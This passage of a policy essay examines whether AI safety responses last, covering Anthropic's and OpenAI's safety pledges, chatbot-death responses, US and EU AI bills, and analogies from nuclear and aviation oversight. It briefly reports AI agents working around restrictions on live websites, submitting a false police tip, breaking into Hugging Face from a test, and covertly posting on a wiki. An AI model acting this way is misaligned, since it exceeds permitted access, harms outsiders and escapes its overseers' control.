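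OpenAI may have kept its word under the broader definition, but it has not published the accounts that would settle this for either version. The original promise specified a percentage, a recipient and a deadline, but it gave no one outside the company the right to check it and set no schedule. Without a schedule, OpenAI could in principle have left most of the computing power until the end of the four years, in July 2027.

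### Anthropic's promise to stop

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 required safeguards to be ready before the company developed more capable models. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the industry, described its core as a pledge to stop building systems whose capabilities exceeded the company's ability to control them.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to hold back on its own, 29 months after making it. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that stopping would not help anyone if competitors carried on, and that unilateral commitments no longer made sense given how fast AI was advancing. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It still allows for delay, mainly if Anthropic believes both that it is ahead of its competitors and that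 the risk of catastrophe is significant. It also adds regular public risk reports.

Anthropic's argument has some merit. If a careful company stops and a careless one takes the lead, the danger may increase, and openly revising a promise is better than quietly ignoring it. But competition was foreseeable in 2023. A promise to stop is useful only when stopping would put the company at a disadvantage, and Anthropic withdrew its promise as that disadvantage was growing. Even if the change was sensible, other companies and governments will find it harder to rely on the next voluntary limit.

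Some of the policy survived in another form. In August 2026 Anthropic argued in a 186-page risk report that it did not need to copy OpenAI's pause, because its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require one (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026).

Anthropic then moved back towards caution. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. In November, Amodei (2026) reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that outside evaluators had begun working inside the company with access similar to employees', as he had promised. He still considered a pause infeasible and undesirable, but said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. This resembles the old pledge, but it sets no test for when to stop and leaves that judgement to the company's leaders.

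Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler's theory that organisations swing between safety and other goals would fit this sequence of a loosened promise in February, alarming incidents in the summer and new commitments in the autumn. But a few months of statements are weak evidence for the theory, and Anthropic's pace of development did not follow them. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, reported an outside estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. This does not break a promise, because Amodei had asked for a collective slowdown and had not promised that Anthropic would slow down alone. But his call for a slowdown is not evidence that Anthropic has slowed down.

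### After chatbot-related deaths

Companies that make public chatbots have had longer to respond to a different kind of incident. In February 2024, Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old boy in Florida, died by suicide after months of conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI, a service that lets people talk to invented characters. His death drew public attention in October, when his mother sued the company.

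On the day the lawsuit became public, Character.AI announced that it had hired a head of trust and safety, a head of content policy and more safety engineers within the previous six months. It also introduced a message directing users to a crisis line when they wrote about self-harm. The company gave no staff totals. The hires came before the news coverage, so the coverage cannot have caused them. They may have been a response to the death or part of the normal development of a young company with millions of users.

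A year later, in October 2025, Character.AI made a larger change, announcing that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18 by November 25 and limit them to two hours a day until then. MINT Research's *Regulation and AI Governance* (2026) reports that the company also introduced age checks and founded a non-profit AI Safety Lab, after the deaths of at least two teenagers. Character.AI's response therefore kept growing for at least 20 months after the first death. Further cases and lawsuits kept up the pressure, much as Robert Williams's lawsuit did in Detroit.

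OpenAI responded faster to a similar case, but later partly reversed its response. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had discussed suicide with ChatGPT before his death in April 2025, sued the company that August. OpenAI launched parental controls about five weeks later. In mid-October, seven weeks after the lawsuit, Altman announced that the company would relax ChatGPT's restrictions in most cases, saying it had reduced the serious mental-health problems. Later that month, OpenAI reported that an updated model gave 65% to 80% fewer unsatisfactory answers in sensitive conversations.

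It can be reasonable to relax a broad restriction once a more precise one works, and adults who had no such problems found the broad one frustrating. Judging whether it was reasonable here means relying on OpenAI's measurements of its own product. If the retained share were based on the number of restrictions, it would have fallen that autumn, even if the average vulnerable user was better protected than before.

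Outsiders can track restrictions on a product more easily than hires. Researchers can open an account with a teenager's age every year and see whether the chats are still blocked, but they have no similar test for whether a safety engineer's job still exists.

### Anthropic's tests without the internet

In October 2026 Anthropic reported that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal use, usually by working around a restriction instead of stopping. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. In July, one model submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, and the company took two months to detect and report it. Anthropic considered the overall impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

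When Anthropic argued in August that its safeguards made a pause unnecessary, the July case had already happened but had not yet come to light. The argument therefore didn't account for at least one relevant failure. A company's confidence in its safeguards is justified only to the extent that it can notice when they fail. The July case doesn't prove that Anthropic should have paused its training, though, since a false tip is far less serious than the Hugging Face break-in.

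Suspending live internet access in tests is easier to announce than to maintain. Models increasingly work on the live internet, so tests without it may miss problems that customers later encounter, and Anthropic's own safety staff may be among those who want the access back. Anthropic could end the suspension without any loss of protection if it replaced it with a realistic copy of the internet or much closer supervision. It would therefore be useful to check what replaced the suspension as well as how long it lasted.

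### What the companies' own disclosures leave open

Most of this evidence covers less than five months. At American coal mines, safety stayed high for two years after a fatal accident before it began to decline. A response to an AI incident could likewise show no decline in December 2026 and still be gone by 2028. The evidence so far is enough to identify measures that were short from the start, such as the two-week pause, but not to tell a lasting change from one that has not yet begun to fade.

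The companies also choose what to report. Anthropic chose which week its compute estimate covered, and OpenAI reported the cost of monitoring but not how much it monitored. They may have had good reasons, since both measurements were new and difficult. But a company that publishes a figure voluntarily can stop when the figure becomes embarrassing, so it is most likely to stop when its safety investment falls.

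Some incidents become public late. According to Fortune (2026), evidence emerged in early September that a different group of OpenAI agents had taken over a page on a German wiki and that the company had not disclosed it. The Next Web reported that the agents had been posting there for two months. An analyst who dated OpenAI's response only from announced incidents would have missed this one, which may also have influenced the response.

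Outside evaluators can reduce these problems but not remove them. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, worked with Anthropic's internal data and staff for about 11 weeks to produce the estimate that Chan and Huamani reported. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) leaves out most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, because Anthropic removed it, saying it could help other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose the removals. Readers get an independent judgement, which is worth more than the company's own, but they can't check how METR reached it. The project also measured the speed of AI research, so it would not have shown whether safety spending had lasted.

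Audited reports on computing power, which Lifland proposed, are another possibility. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) suggest that companies log every use of their chips and publish totals by purpose. They warn that the basic version would fail if companies had a strong reason to cheat, and estimate that additional checks could limit the error to about 6%. That might be enough to verify a large cut in research on new capabilities. It would be much less useful for tracking safety work, because an error of even three percentage points could hide a halving of a share as small as the one Anthropic reported.

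OpenAI has promised to work with other frontier labs on common standards, with or without government support, and to advocate international rules on when development should slow or stop. A modest first step would be for the labs to agree on what counts as safety work. They could then publish comparable figures for safety staff and computing power on the same date every year.

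## From incident to bill to law

Lawmakers' responses are easier to trace than companies' because legislative records show how soon a bill follows an incident, whether it becomes law, and how much of the original proposal remains when the law takes effect.

### A benchmark from mass shootings

Some of the best measurements of how sudden harm affects legislation come from studies of American gun policy. *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2019) covers 20,409 gun bills that US state legislatures considered between 1990 and 2014, of which 3,199 became law. It defines a mass shooting as one that killed at least four people besides the shooter, had no link to gangs, drugs or other crime, and was not mainly a family killing.

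They compared states that had a mass shooting with states that did not, before and after the event:

expected bills = exp(state's usual level + national effect of the year + state's own trend + β × shooting in the previous year + other factors)

A mass shooting led to 15% more gun bills in the following year (β ≈ 0.14), or 2.4 more in an average state. The increase was larger when more people died and when the press covered the shooting more.

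The effect on laws was very different. In states where Republicans controlled the legislature, the number of new laws that loosened gun restrictions roughly doubled in the year after a mass shooting. The researchers found no significant effect on laws in states where Democrats controlled the legislature, or on laws that tightened restrictions.

The second of these null results is weaker than it sounds. Two people read a summary of each law, and they agreed that it clearly tightened or loosened restrictions in only 37% of cases. That left about 1,200 laws, fewer than one per state per year, so the study could have missed a moderate increase. It also could not detect a national reaction, because a shooting that prompted new bills in every state would leave no difference between states.

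Even so, the study shows why the number of bills is a poor measure of a lasting response. A single legislator can introduce a bill within days, with little effort, and get credit from worried voters whether or not it passes. Only 16% of the gun bills became law, and at that rate 2.4 extra bills would produce fewer than 0.4 extra laws. A count also combines bills with opposing aims. This is also true of AI bills, some of which would restrict developers while others would stop states from restricting them.

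Passing a law doesn't guarantee its enforcement either. According to UCLA Anderson Review, more than 400 American cities and towns adopted resolutions against enforcing new gun restrictions.

### Whether lawmakers follow the public

Gun policy had two well-organised sides long before any of these shootings. Opinions on AI are less settled, so public concern might have more influence on what lawmakers do. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, tested this using about 4.9 million public tweets with the hashtag #AI and 1,477 tweets about AI by members of Congress, all from 2017 to 2019.

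In weeks when public tweeting about AI rose by one standard deviation, Congress tweeted 22.4% more about AI. The reverse relationship was much weaker, at 2.4%, which suggests that lawmakers followed the public more than they led it. Public tweeting about AI and the economy was associated with a 20.2% increase in congressional tweets on that theme. The increase for ethics, a category that included safety, was 13.1%, but Schiff could not rule out chance.

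The 22.4% increase amounts to about one and a half extra tweets a week from the whole of Congress, and posting a tweet takes a politician even less effort than introducing a bill. Schiff also warns that the public and Congress may both have been reacting to something else, such as a focusing event. The data end three years before ChatGPT, when far fewer people used AI or worried about it. The study therefore supports a link between public and political attention but provides little evidence on whether either leads to law.

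### Public concern after July 2026

Polls taken before the Hugging Face incident show that concern about AI does not always fall back after rising. The Pew Research Center has repeatedly asked Americans whether they are more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI. The share who were more concerned rose from 38% in late 2022 to 52% in the summer of 2023, after ChatGPT's release. It was still 50% in 2025, which looks more like a lasting increase than a short spike in attention.

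More recent polls show widespread concern about AI, but they don't measure how much of it the incident caused. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 91% of Americans wanted safety guardrails for AI and 74% did not trust the leaders of AI companies. More than half thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, up from 44% in Quinnipiac's April 2025 poll. Too much happened between the two polls to attribute the rise to any one event.

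When 91% of people already want guardrails, that share can hardly rise after an incident, so it is a poor way to detect a spike. A better measure would be the share who choose AI as one of the country's most important problems, because they would have to rank it above the economy or health care.

Search data and news counts can detect shorter changes, but both need care. Google scores searches relative to the busiest period on the chart. If searches for AI safety surged again in September, July's score could fall even though the number of searches in July had not changed. Totals from the OECD's news monitor cannot show whether coverage peaked in July and then declined. Weekly counts of articles about the Hugging Face incident would be more useful.

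Political concern showed little sign of fading by early December. Senator Bernie Sanders told CNN that AI had become a major issue in the midterm campaign across the country, though he advocates strict limits on AI and may have been inclined to think so. New events also left no quiet period in which concern could fade. A safety researcher's resignation made news in September, Anthropic disclosed its own models' unintended actions in October, and California sued OpenAI in November.

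### Money and organised pressure

Birkland's work on focusing events suggests that attention lasts longer when organised groups have a stake in the problem. Such groups were spending heavily on both sides of the debate over AI regulation before July 2026. Leading the Future, a network of political committees backed by AI investors and executives, raised about $125 million in 2025 to support candidates who favour light regulation. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

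This money was committed at least five months before the Hugging Face incident, so it belongs to the baseline trend. To find the incident's effect, researchers could compare monthly donations before and after July. Official filings would allow this for many political committees, but some non-profit groups do not have to name their donors. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that AI spending in the 2028 election will probably far exceed midterm spending.

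The incident did give existing groups a shared cause. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI 2026) joined organisations ranging from Consumer Reports to the conservative Institute for Family Studies in a letter urging the Senate to pass binding safety standards. They cited the summer's incidents and several whistleblowers' accounts, and asked for mandatory independent audits and for Congress to leave stronger state laws in place. Most of the signatories had worked on technology policy or consumer protection for years, so they are likely to keep pressing after news coverage of the incident ends.

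### Two days to a bill, and then a stall

OpenAI disclosed its agents' part in the break-in on July 21, 2026. On July 23, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. *US bill would let DHS shut down 'rogue' AI models* (Stan, 2026) describes the incident as the trigger. The bill would require developers of the most powerful models to keep the ability to slow or shut them down, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown.

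The bill would probably not have covered the incident that prompted it. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it applies only to systems that a company offers to others and that earned at least $500 million in the previous year. It also excludes incidents in "structured testing". The break-in began during such a test and involved an unreleased model. Officials might argue that the agents left the test when they entered Hugging Face's systems, but the model would still have had no customers and no revenue. Lawmakers could fix this with an amendment, but as introduced, the bill is the kind of fast response Leicht feared, one that misses part of the problem.

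The Senate took longer. On September 10, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties, including Republican Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar, were negotiating a safety bill and might introduce it the following week. According to *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse), their main motive was the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had warned that the race to build self-improving AI could lead to human extinction. The effort came seven weeks after the Hugging Face break-in but probably shouldn't be credited to it, because a resignation is not an AI incident. The summer's incidents may still have made Coxon's warning more believable.

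The senators were discussing a "duty of care" that would let the commerce secretary ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). But on September 16, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the chance to act before the November elections was almost gone. The talks, which had momentum 19 days earlier, were at a standstill by September 29, according to the same reporters' *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*. Cruz said that any committee vote would have to wait until after the election.

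Other bills were also stuck. Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, counted dozens that would regulate the industry or help it grow. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that none of the eleven AI bills that cleared a committee over the summer had reached the House floor by September 17.

The delay came despite plenty of attention. In the same week, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were calling for the industry to slow down, and senators from both parties were pressing for a vote (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). But President Trump still opposed regulation, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026), and Congress had yet to agree on a budget. Eight weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, the Democratic senator Mark Warner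 said, "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). He evidently did not think the break-in had been such a moment for Congress.

### The proposals of December 2026

Proposals became stronger over the autumn, which suggests that political interest was not fading steadily. The FRONTIER Act, for example, began as a draft by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan that would have overridden state AI rules for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported on the draft in early June, almost seven weeks before OpenAI's disclosure, so the incident cannot have prompted it. The version they later introduced would still have barred states from placing new duties on AI developers in several areas. On November 19, Trahan published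 a summary of a revised bill that would keep state laws if they offer more protection.

The revision may have reduced support for the bill, as Obernolte had not formally signed on to it by early December. Two other proposals came out that week, the MONITOR Act and a draft of the SAFE AI Act. The table compares the four main proposals, none of which had become law by December 4.

| Proposal | What it would do | Status |
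|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Let the government order a slowdown or shutdown | In a House committee since July; one main sponsor from each party |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Create a regulator and outside evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards | Summary published in November; talks with Obernolte continuing |
| MONITOR Act | Require approval before a company releases an advanced model | Introduced by a Democratic senator |
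| SAFE AI Act | Place government evaluators inside companies, set safety standards and allow limits on how fast capabilities grow | Discussion draft with one Republican backer |

Hashim, Irwin and Ford consider SAFE the strongest of the recent bills but warn that most of its measures would not start until 18 months after it passed. Even if Congress passed it in January 2027, those measures would start in July 2028, two years after the Hugging Face incident. However, the power to halt a dangerous model in an emergency would take effect almost immediately.

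All four proposals face an earlier deadline, because bills that have not passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027 will lapse. Sponsors can reintroduce them, but committees have to start again. A count of active bills would drop to zero that day even if every sponsor remained committed. The new Congress might help the proposals, since Democrats will control the House and Lieu will join their leadership. If so, an election will have reopened what Kingdon calls the policy window without any new incident.

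A weak law could also stop a stronger one from passing later. In October the press published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating among lawmakers. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft was weaker than the FRONTIER Act and that passing it could delay tougher rules for years. Hashim is a commentator who favours those rules, but the concern is reasonable, because lawmakers who have just passed an AI law can tell voters that they have dealt with the problem.

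### Investigations, a lawsuit and the White House

Investigators and courts can act on an incident without a new law. In September the Republican senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions about the break-in and planned a Senate investigation. On November 16, California sued the company, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. Such a case can last for years and force a company to hand over internal documents, so it may keep an incident under scrutiny long after the press stops covering it. Robert Williams's lawsuit against Detroit similarly prolonged scrutiny of facial recognition.

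Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the European Commission was planning formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month. Some lawyers argue that the EU's AI Act exempts research, so it does not cover tests like OpenAI's. California's SB 53 has a narrower exception, for deception that a test was meant to provoke. Lawmakers had good reasons to exempt tests, because companies should be able to look for dangerous behaviour without fear of punishment. But the Hugging Face incident showed that a test can harm outsiders. A better rule might protect companies that find a problem inside a secure test but hold them responsible if the problem gets out.

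The White House also moved faster than Congress. In August it gave a few companies an unpublished outline of a voluntary safety framework. By early December, a White House body called the SI Force had told frontier labs to hire outside safety auditors by December 31. Hashim and colleagues wrote that the MONITOR Act would in effect write the administration's existing approval process into law. The president had opposed regulation as recently as September, and the new policy could be reversed just as quickly, because a president can usually change such a policy without a vote in Congress.

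### California's chatbot law

The response to teenagers' deaths after conversations with chatbots is a more complete example. The mother of one of the teenagers, Sewell Setzer, sued Character.AI in October 2024. Three months later, California state senator Steve Padilla introduced SB 243, a bill on companion chatbots, and Setzer's mother campaigned for it. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill in October 2025, and it took effect in January 2026.

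The law requires operators to have a procedure for users who mention suicide. If an operator knows that a user is a child, it must remind them at least every three hours that they are talking to a machine and should take a break. Padilla and other supporters repeatedly pointed to Setzer's death, so it clearly helped to cause the law. A lawsuit that Adam Raine's parents filed against OpenAI in August 2025, shortly before the final votes, added to the pressure to pass it.

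Legislators weakened the bill before they passed it. Among other changes, they removed a ban on using unpredictable rewards to keep people chatting. On the day he signed it, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill that would have kept many chatbots away from children. The strongest proposals therefore failed when attention was near its peak, probably because companies were also lobbying hardest then.

SB 243 lets people harmed by a violation sue for at least $1,000 per violation, which may help the law last because enforcement does not depend entirely on an agency's budget. Operators must also start sending the state annual reports in July 2027, almost three years after the lawsuit that brought Setzer's death to public attention. Those reports will be an early test of whether companies still take the law seriously.

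### Sexual deepfakes and the Grok scandal

Laws on sexual deepfakes have had much broader political support. In October 2023, teenage girls in Texas and New Jersey learned that classmates had used AI to make fake nude pictures of them. The following June, Cruz and Klobuchar introduced the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish such pictures and requires websites to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. The House passed it 409 to 2, and Trump signed it in May 2025.

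The same two senators got a deepfake law passed but stalled on AI safety sixteen months later. The deepfake law addressed harm to identifiable victims, had a narrow purpose and had the support of several large technology companies. A frontier AI bill would impose continuing duties on powerful companies to prevent harms that most voters have never experienced.

Websites had a year to prepare for the removal rule. During that year, a major scandal broke over Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. Around the start of 2026, people used it to make sexual images of women and children from ordinary photos posted on the social network X. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made about three million sexualised images in 11 days. The ban on publishing such images already applied, but the removal rule did not start until May.

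Britain had a similar gap. A 2025 law made it a crime to create such images, but the government had not brought that part into force when the scandal broke. It did so about a month later, in February 2026. The incident probably ended the delay, but it did not lead to the offence itself.

X restricted Grok's image tools within weeks. Regulators in Britain, California and the EU opened investigations. The US Senate passed a bill that would let victims sue, as it had before the bill died in the House in 2024. Public anger over the scandal also led European lawmakers to add a ban on AI tools for making such images, even as they delayed rules on other harms. The ban was part of a package that otherwise mostly relaxed the AI Act.

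### Frontier laws in California and New York

The main American laws on frontier AI did not begin with an incident. California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, mainly because of warnings about future catastrophes. The bill would have required developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models and to hire independent auditors. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September and asked a group of experts for advice.

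Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower law by the same senator, Scott Wiener. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state, and it protects whistleblowers. It does not require audits or a way to shut models down. The maximum penalty for a violation is $1 million, which is small for companies of this size. In February 2026, a month after the law took effect, the watchdog group the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking it by releasing a model without safeguards that its own plan required. OpenAI denied this.

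In September 2026, seven weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, California restored part of what the veto had removed. Newsom signed SB 813, under which a state agency will designate independent organisations to assess frontier models, and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors. Neither requires a kill switch. Legislators had introduced both bills in early 2025, so the incident did not inspire them, though it may have made them easier to pass. The agency has until January 2028 to implement SB 813 and until January 2029 to set up the register, so their effect will depend largely on whether the state keeps funding and staffing the work until then.

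New York weakened its RAISE Act after the legislature passed it. The version passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that legislators amend it. The amended law drops the ban and cuts the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. It creates a new office to oversee frontier developers but does not take effect until January 2027.

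A later federal law could override both states' laws. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order against state AI regulation, but Lieu's office argued that only Congress could replace state laws with a national framework. The recent federal proposals would keep stronger state rules, so SB 53 and the RAISE Act seem less likely to be overridden than they did in June.

### The EU's delays

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, before any of the incidents discussed here. Legislators added rules for general-purpose models after ChatGPT's release, so a successful product changed the law more than any accident did. The act came into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

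Rules for high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan, were due to apply from the same month. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay, arguing that the technical standards that companies needed were not ready. European companies and the US government had also pressed for looser rules. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and member states agreed to postpone most of these rules until December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products until August 2028.

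The agreement came two months before the Hugging Face incident, so it is not evidence that interest in the incident had faded. It also did not affect the Commission's new powers over frontier labs. A delay is better than a repeal, but it gives opponents another 16 months to ask for further changes, and people have to wait for protection they would have had from August 2026.

### How long each step took

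Each period in the table starts on the date the public learned of the incident, or with the first bill if no single incident led to the law.

| Measure | Starting point | Bill | Enactment | Entry into force | Weakening or delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Hugging Face incident, July 2026 | 2 days | Not enacted | Not in force | None so far |
| California's audit laws | Hugging Face incident, July 2026 | Already introduced | 7 weeks | Main deadlines in 2028 and 2029 | None so far |
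| California's chatbot law | Setzer lawsuit, October 2024 | 3 months | 12 months | 14 months | Weakened before passage |
| Take It Down Act | School deepfakes, October 2023 | 8 months | 19 months | Removal rule after 31 months | None so far |
| British deepfake offence | Grok scandal, January 2026 | Already introduced | Already enacted | 1 month | None so far |
| SB 53 | SB 1047, February 2024 | Start | 19 months | 23 months | Narrower than the vetoed bill |
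| RAISE Act | First bill, March 2025 | Start | 9 months | 22 months | Ban dropped and fines cut before entry into force |
| EU AI Act | Proposal, April 2021 | Start | 38 months | In stages from 2025 | High-risk rules delayed by 16 months |

The two fastest legal changes, California's audit laws and the British offence, both used text legislators had written before the incident. This fits Kingdon's view that a proposal has to be ready when a policy window opens. It does not prove that preparation was decisive, because the table leaves out prepared bills that failed despite an incident, including the stricter chatbot bill that Newsom vetoed.

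Households buy flood insurance quickly and then gradually let it lapse, whereas these AI laws lost most of their strength before they took effect, through vetoes, amendments and postponements. An analyst who treated a law's strength on its effective date as the peak would miss those losses and overestimate the share retained. For the RAISE Act, the analyst would compare later fines with a maximum of $1 million for a first violation, although the legislature had originally voted for $10 million.

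## Arrangements that have kept safety efforts going

The risk that the US Congress will repeal a law rises for about ten years after the law passes and then drops sharply, according to Washington Monthly's *Repeal Proofing the Biden Administration* (2020). The article cites a study by the political scientists Jordan Ragusa and Nathaniel Birkhead of 111 notable repeals between 1877 and 2012. Laws that one party passed alone are more likely to be repealed, however many votes they received. The EU's AI Act came into force in 2024 and California passed SB 53 in 2025, so if they follow this pattern, their risk of repeal has yet to peak.

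Repeal is a less common threat to new federal programmes than substantial change. In an interview with the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, the political scientist Eric Patashnik cited research on such programmes' first ten years. Each year, a programme had a 4% to 5% chance of ending or changing substantially, but only a 1% chance of ending. At those rates, between a third and two-fifths would end or change substantially within a decade, including about a tenth that would end.

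### How reforms come undone

The law professor John Coffee calls the usual pattern in financial regulation the "regulatory sine curve". After a crash, angry voters help legislators overcome the banks' resistance and pass strict rules. Once the public loses interest, the banks lobby to loosen the rules. *The retreat from systemic risk regulation* (Coffee, 2018) explains this with Mancur Olson's theory that small, well-funded groups organise more easily than large, scattered ones.

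Coffee's main example is the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in 2010 after the financial crisis. Regulators drafted limits on bankers' incentive pay but never adopted them. Congress later raised the threshold for the closest supervision from $50 billion to $250 billion in bank assets. The laws that followed the 1929 crash, however, stayed largely intact for about half a century. Coffee suggests those laws lasted because they had more vivid villains, whereas the danger that one bank's failure will spread to others is abstract, and preventing it can make loans harder to get. The danger of a rare AI catastrophe is similarly abstract, and preventing it could delay products that people want.

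Europe reformed less after the 2008 financial crisis but also reversed less, which Coffee attributes to the fact that no single election could change who runs the EU. That protection has limits, since the EU postponed its rules on high-risk AI before they began to apply.

In *Reforms at Risk*, Patashnik studied reforms in areas such as taxes, farm subsidies, airlines and emissions trading, and concluded that they last when they create groups with a stake in them, break up the old alliances, and lead people to make investments that are hard to reverse. A company that has bought pollution permits, for example, loses money if the government abolishes the permit market. Reforms are in trouble when their benefits are spread thinly and their costs fall heavily on a few, as is the case with AI safety rules. Auditors and assessors who get work from these rules could come to defend them, but they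 would have the same reason to defend a useless audit.

A study of American referendums contradicts part of this account. *How long do policy changes matter* summarises research on more than 800 state policies that voters had narrowly passed or rejected since 1900. Because chance largely decides a very close vote, the rejected policies show what would have happened to the others if they had lost. A century later, just under 80% of the policies that had barely passed were in force, compared with just under 40% of those that had barely failed. The study found no sign that passing a policy increased support for it, and the policies lasted because people stopped thinking about them.

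This evidence suggests that fading attention protects a law, while Coffee argues that it leaves the law exposed. Which of these happens may depend on who is still paying attention. In the referendum study, measures lasted less well if they drew more news coverage or, like taxes, left more room for compromise. AI laws leave such room because legislators can adjust many details, including thresholds, deadlines and fines, and AI companies will keep watching these laws after the public has stopped. The laws may well stay in force in weaker versions.

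### Nuclear plants that inspect one another

In March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. A presidential commission told the nuclear industry to set and police its own standards, and that December the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling later studied INPO as a possible model for the oil industry. INPO inspected every nuclear site every two years with a team of about 20. A third of the team were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities for that one inspection. The process took five to six weeks. INPO showed the results only to the utility's chief executive and the site's managers, but told the government regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC),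 about serious problems.

Each nuclear utility has a financial reason to care how the others run their plants. A bad accident at one could turn the public against all of them. American law also makes nuclear operators share the cost of a very large accident, so they in effect insure one another, as the nuclear commentator Devanney points out. Devanney adds that a plant outside the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) would find insurance nearly impossible to get. INPO's ratings affect a plant's premium and coverage, according to a presentation published by CSIS, a Washington think tank. These pressures recur every year, even if people forget Three Mile Island.

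INPO has certainly lasted. The NRC describes its members as having belonged continuously since it began, and every US utility with a nuclear plant was still a member in April 2026, as Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, reported. Performance also improved greatly. The CSIS presentation compares a typical plant in the 1980s with one about 30 years after INPO's founding:

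| Measure | 1980s | About 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Output as a share of the maximum possible | 63% | 91% |
| Automatic emergency shutdowns per year | 7 | 0 |
| Radiation exposure | Within legal limits | One-sixth of the 1980s level |

INPO wasn't the only reason plants became safer. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Improved Plant Safety Performance* lists changes the regulator made, including at least two resident inspectors at each site and immediate reporting of serious events. Utilities also had a commercial reason to improve. Recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million, an INPO executive told Camacho, so going from seven a year to none would save a plant around $70 million. Safety may not pay for itself as reliably at AI companies.

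The system has failed at least once to spread lessons between plants, which is what it should do best. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten a cavity into the lid of the reactor vessel. According to *Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*, an official task force found that this near miss was preventable, and that the NRC, the plant's owner and the industry had all failed to follow up properly on earlier experience.

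INPO's success has created a new problem, because the NRC plans to reduce inspections partly on the grounds that the industry's safety culture is strong. Yet of nine companies in a government programme for new reactor designs, only one had joined INPO's programme for suppliers by April 2026. Of the others, Aalo Atomics said it was too early to commit fully, and Oklo hoped to join as early as 2026. James Ellis, who used to run INPO, described self-regulation in a presentation as "not perfect and not sufficient" and called for constant vigilance. The financial crisis is a warning of what can happen when self-regulation has no regulator behind it. In 2004 the US securities regulator let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. The regulator's chairman ended the programme in 2008, calling it "fundamentally flawed".

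### Separating safety from the schedule

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has investigated accidents since 1967, but it cannot make rules or fine anyone. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) treats this lack of power as a strength. Companies are more willing to cooperate with an agency that cannot regulate them and is insulated from politics, and taking part gives them access to information about the accident.

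The NTSB also keeps attention on a lesson by holding a recommendation open until a regulator deals with it. The federal crash-reporting order eventually followed one such recommendation, but a regulator can also leave a recommendation unresolved indefinitely, as happened with those the board made after the Tempe crash.

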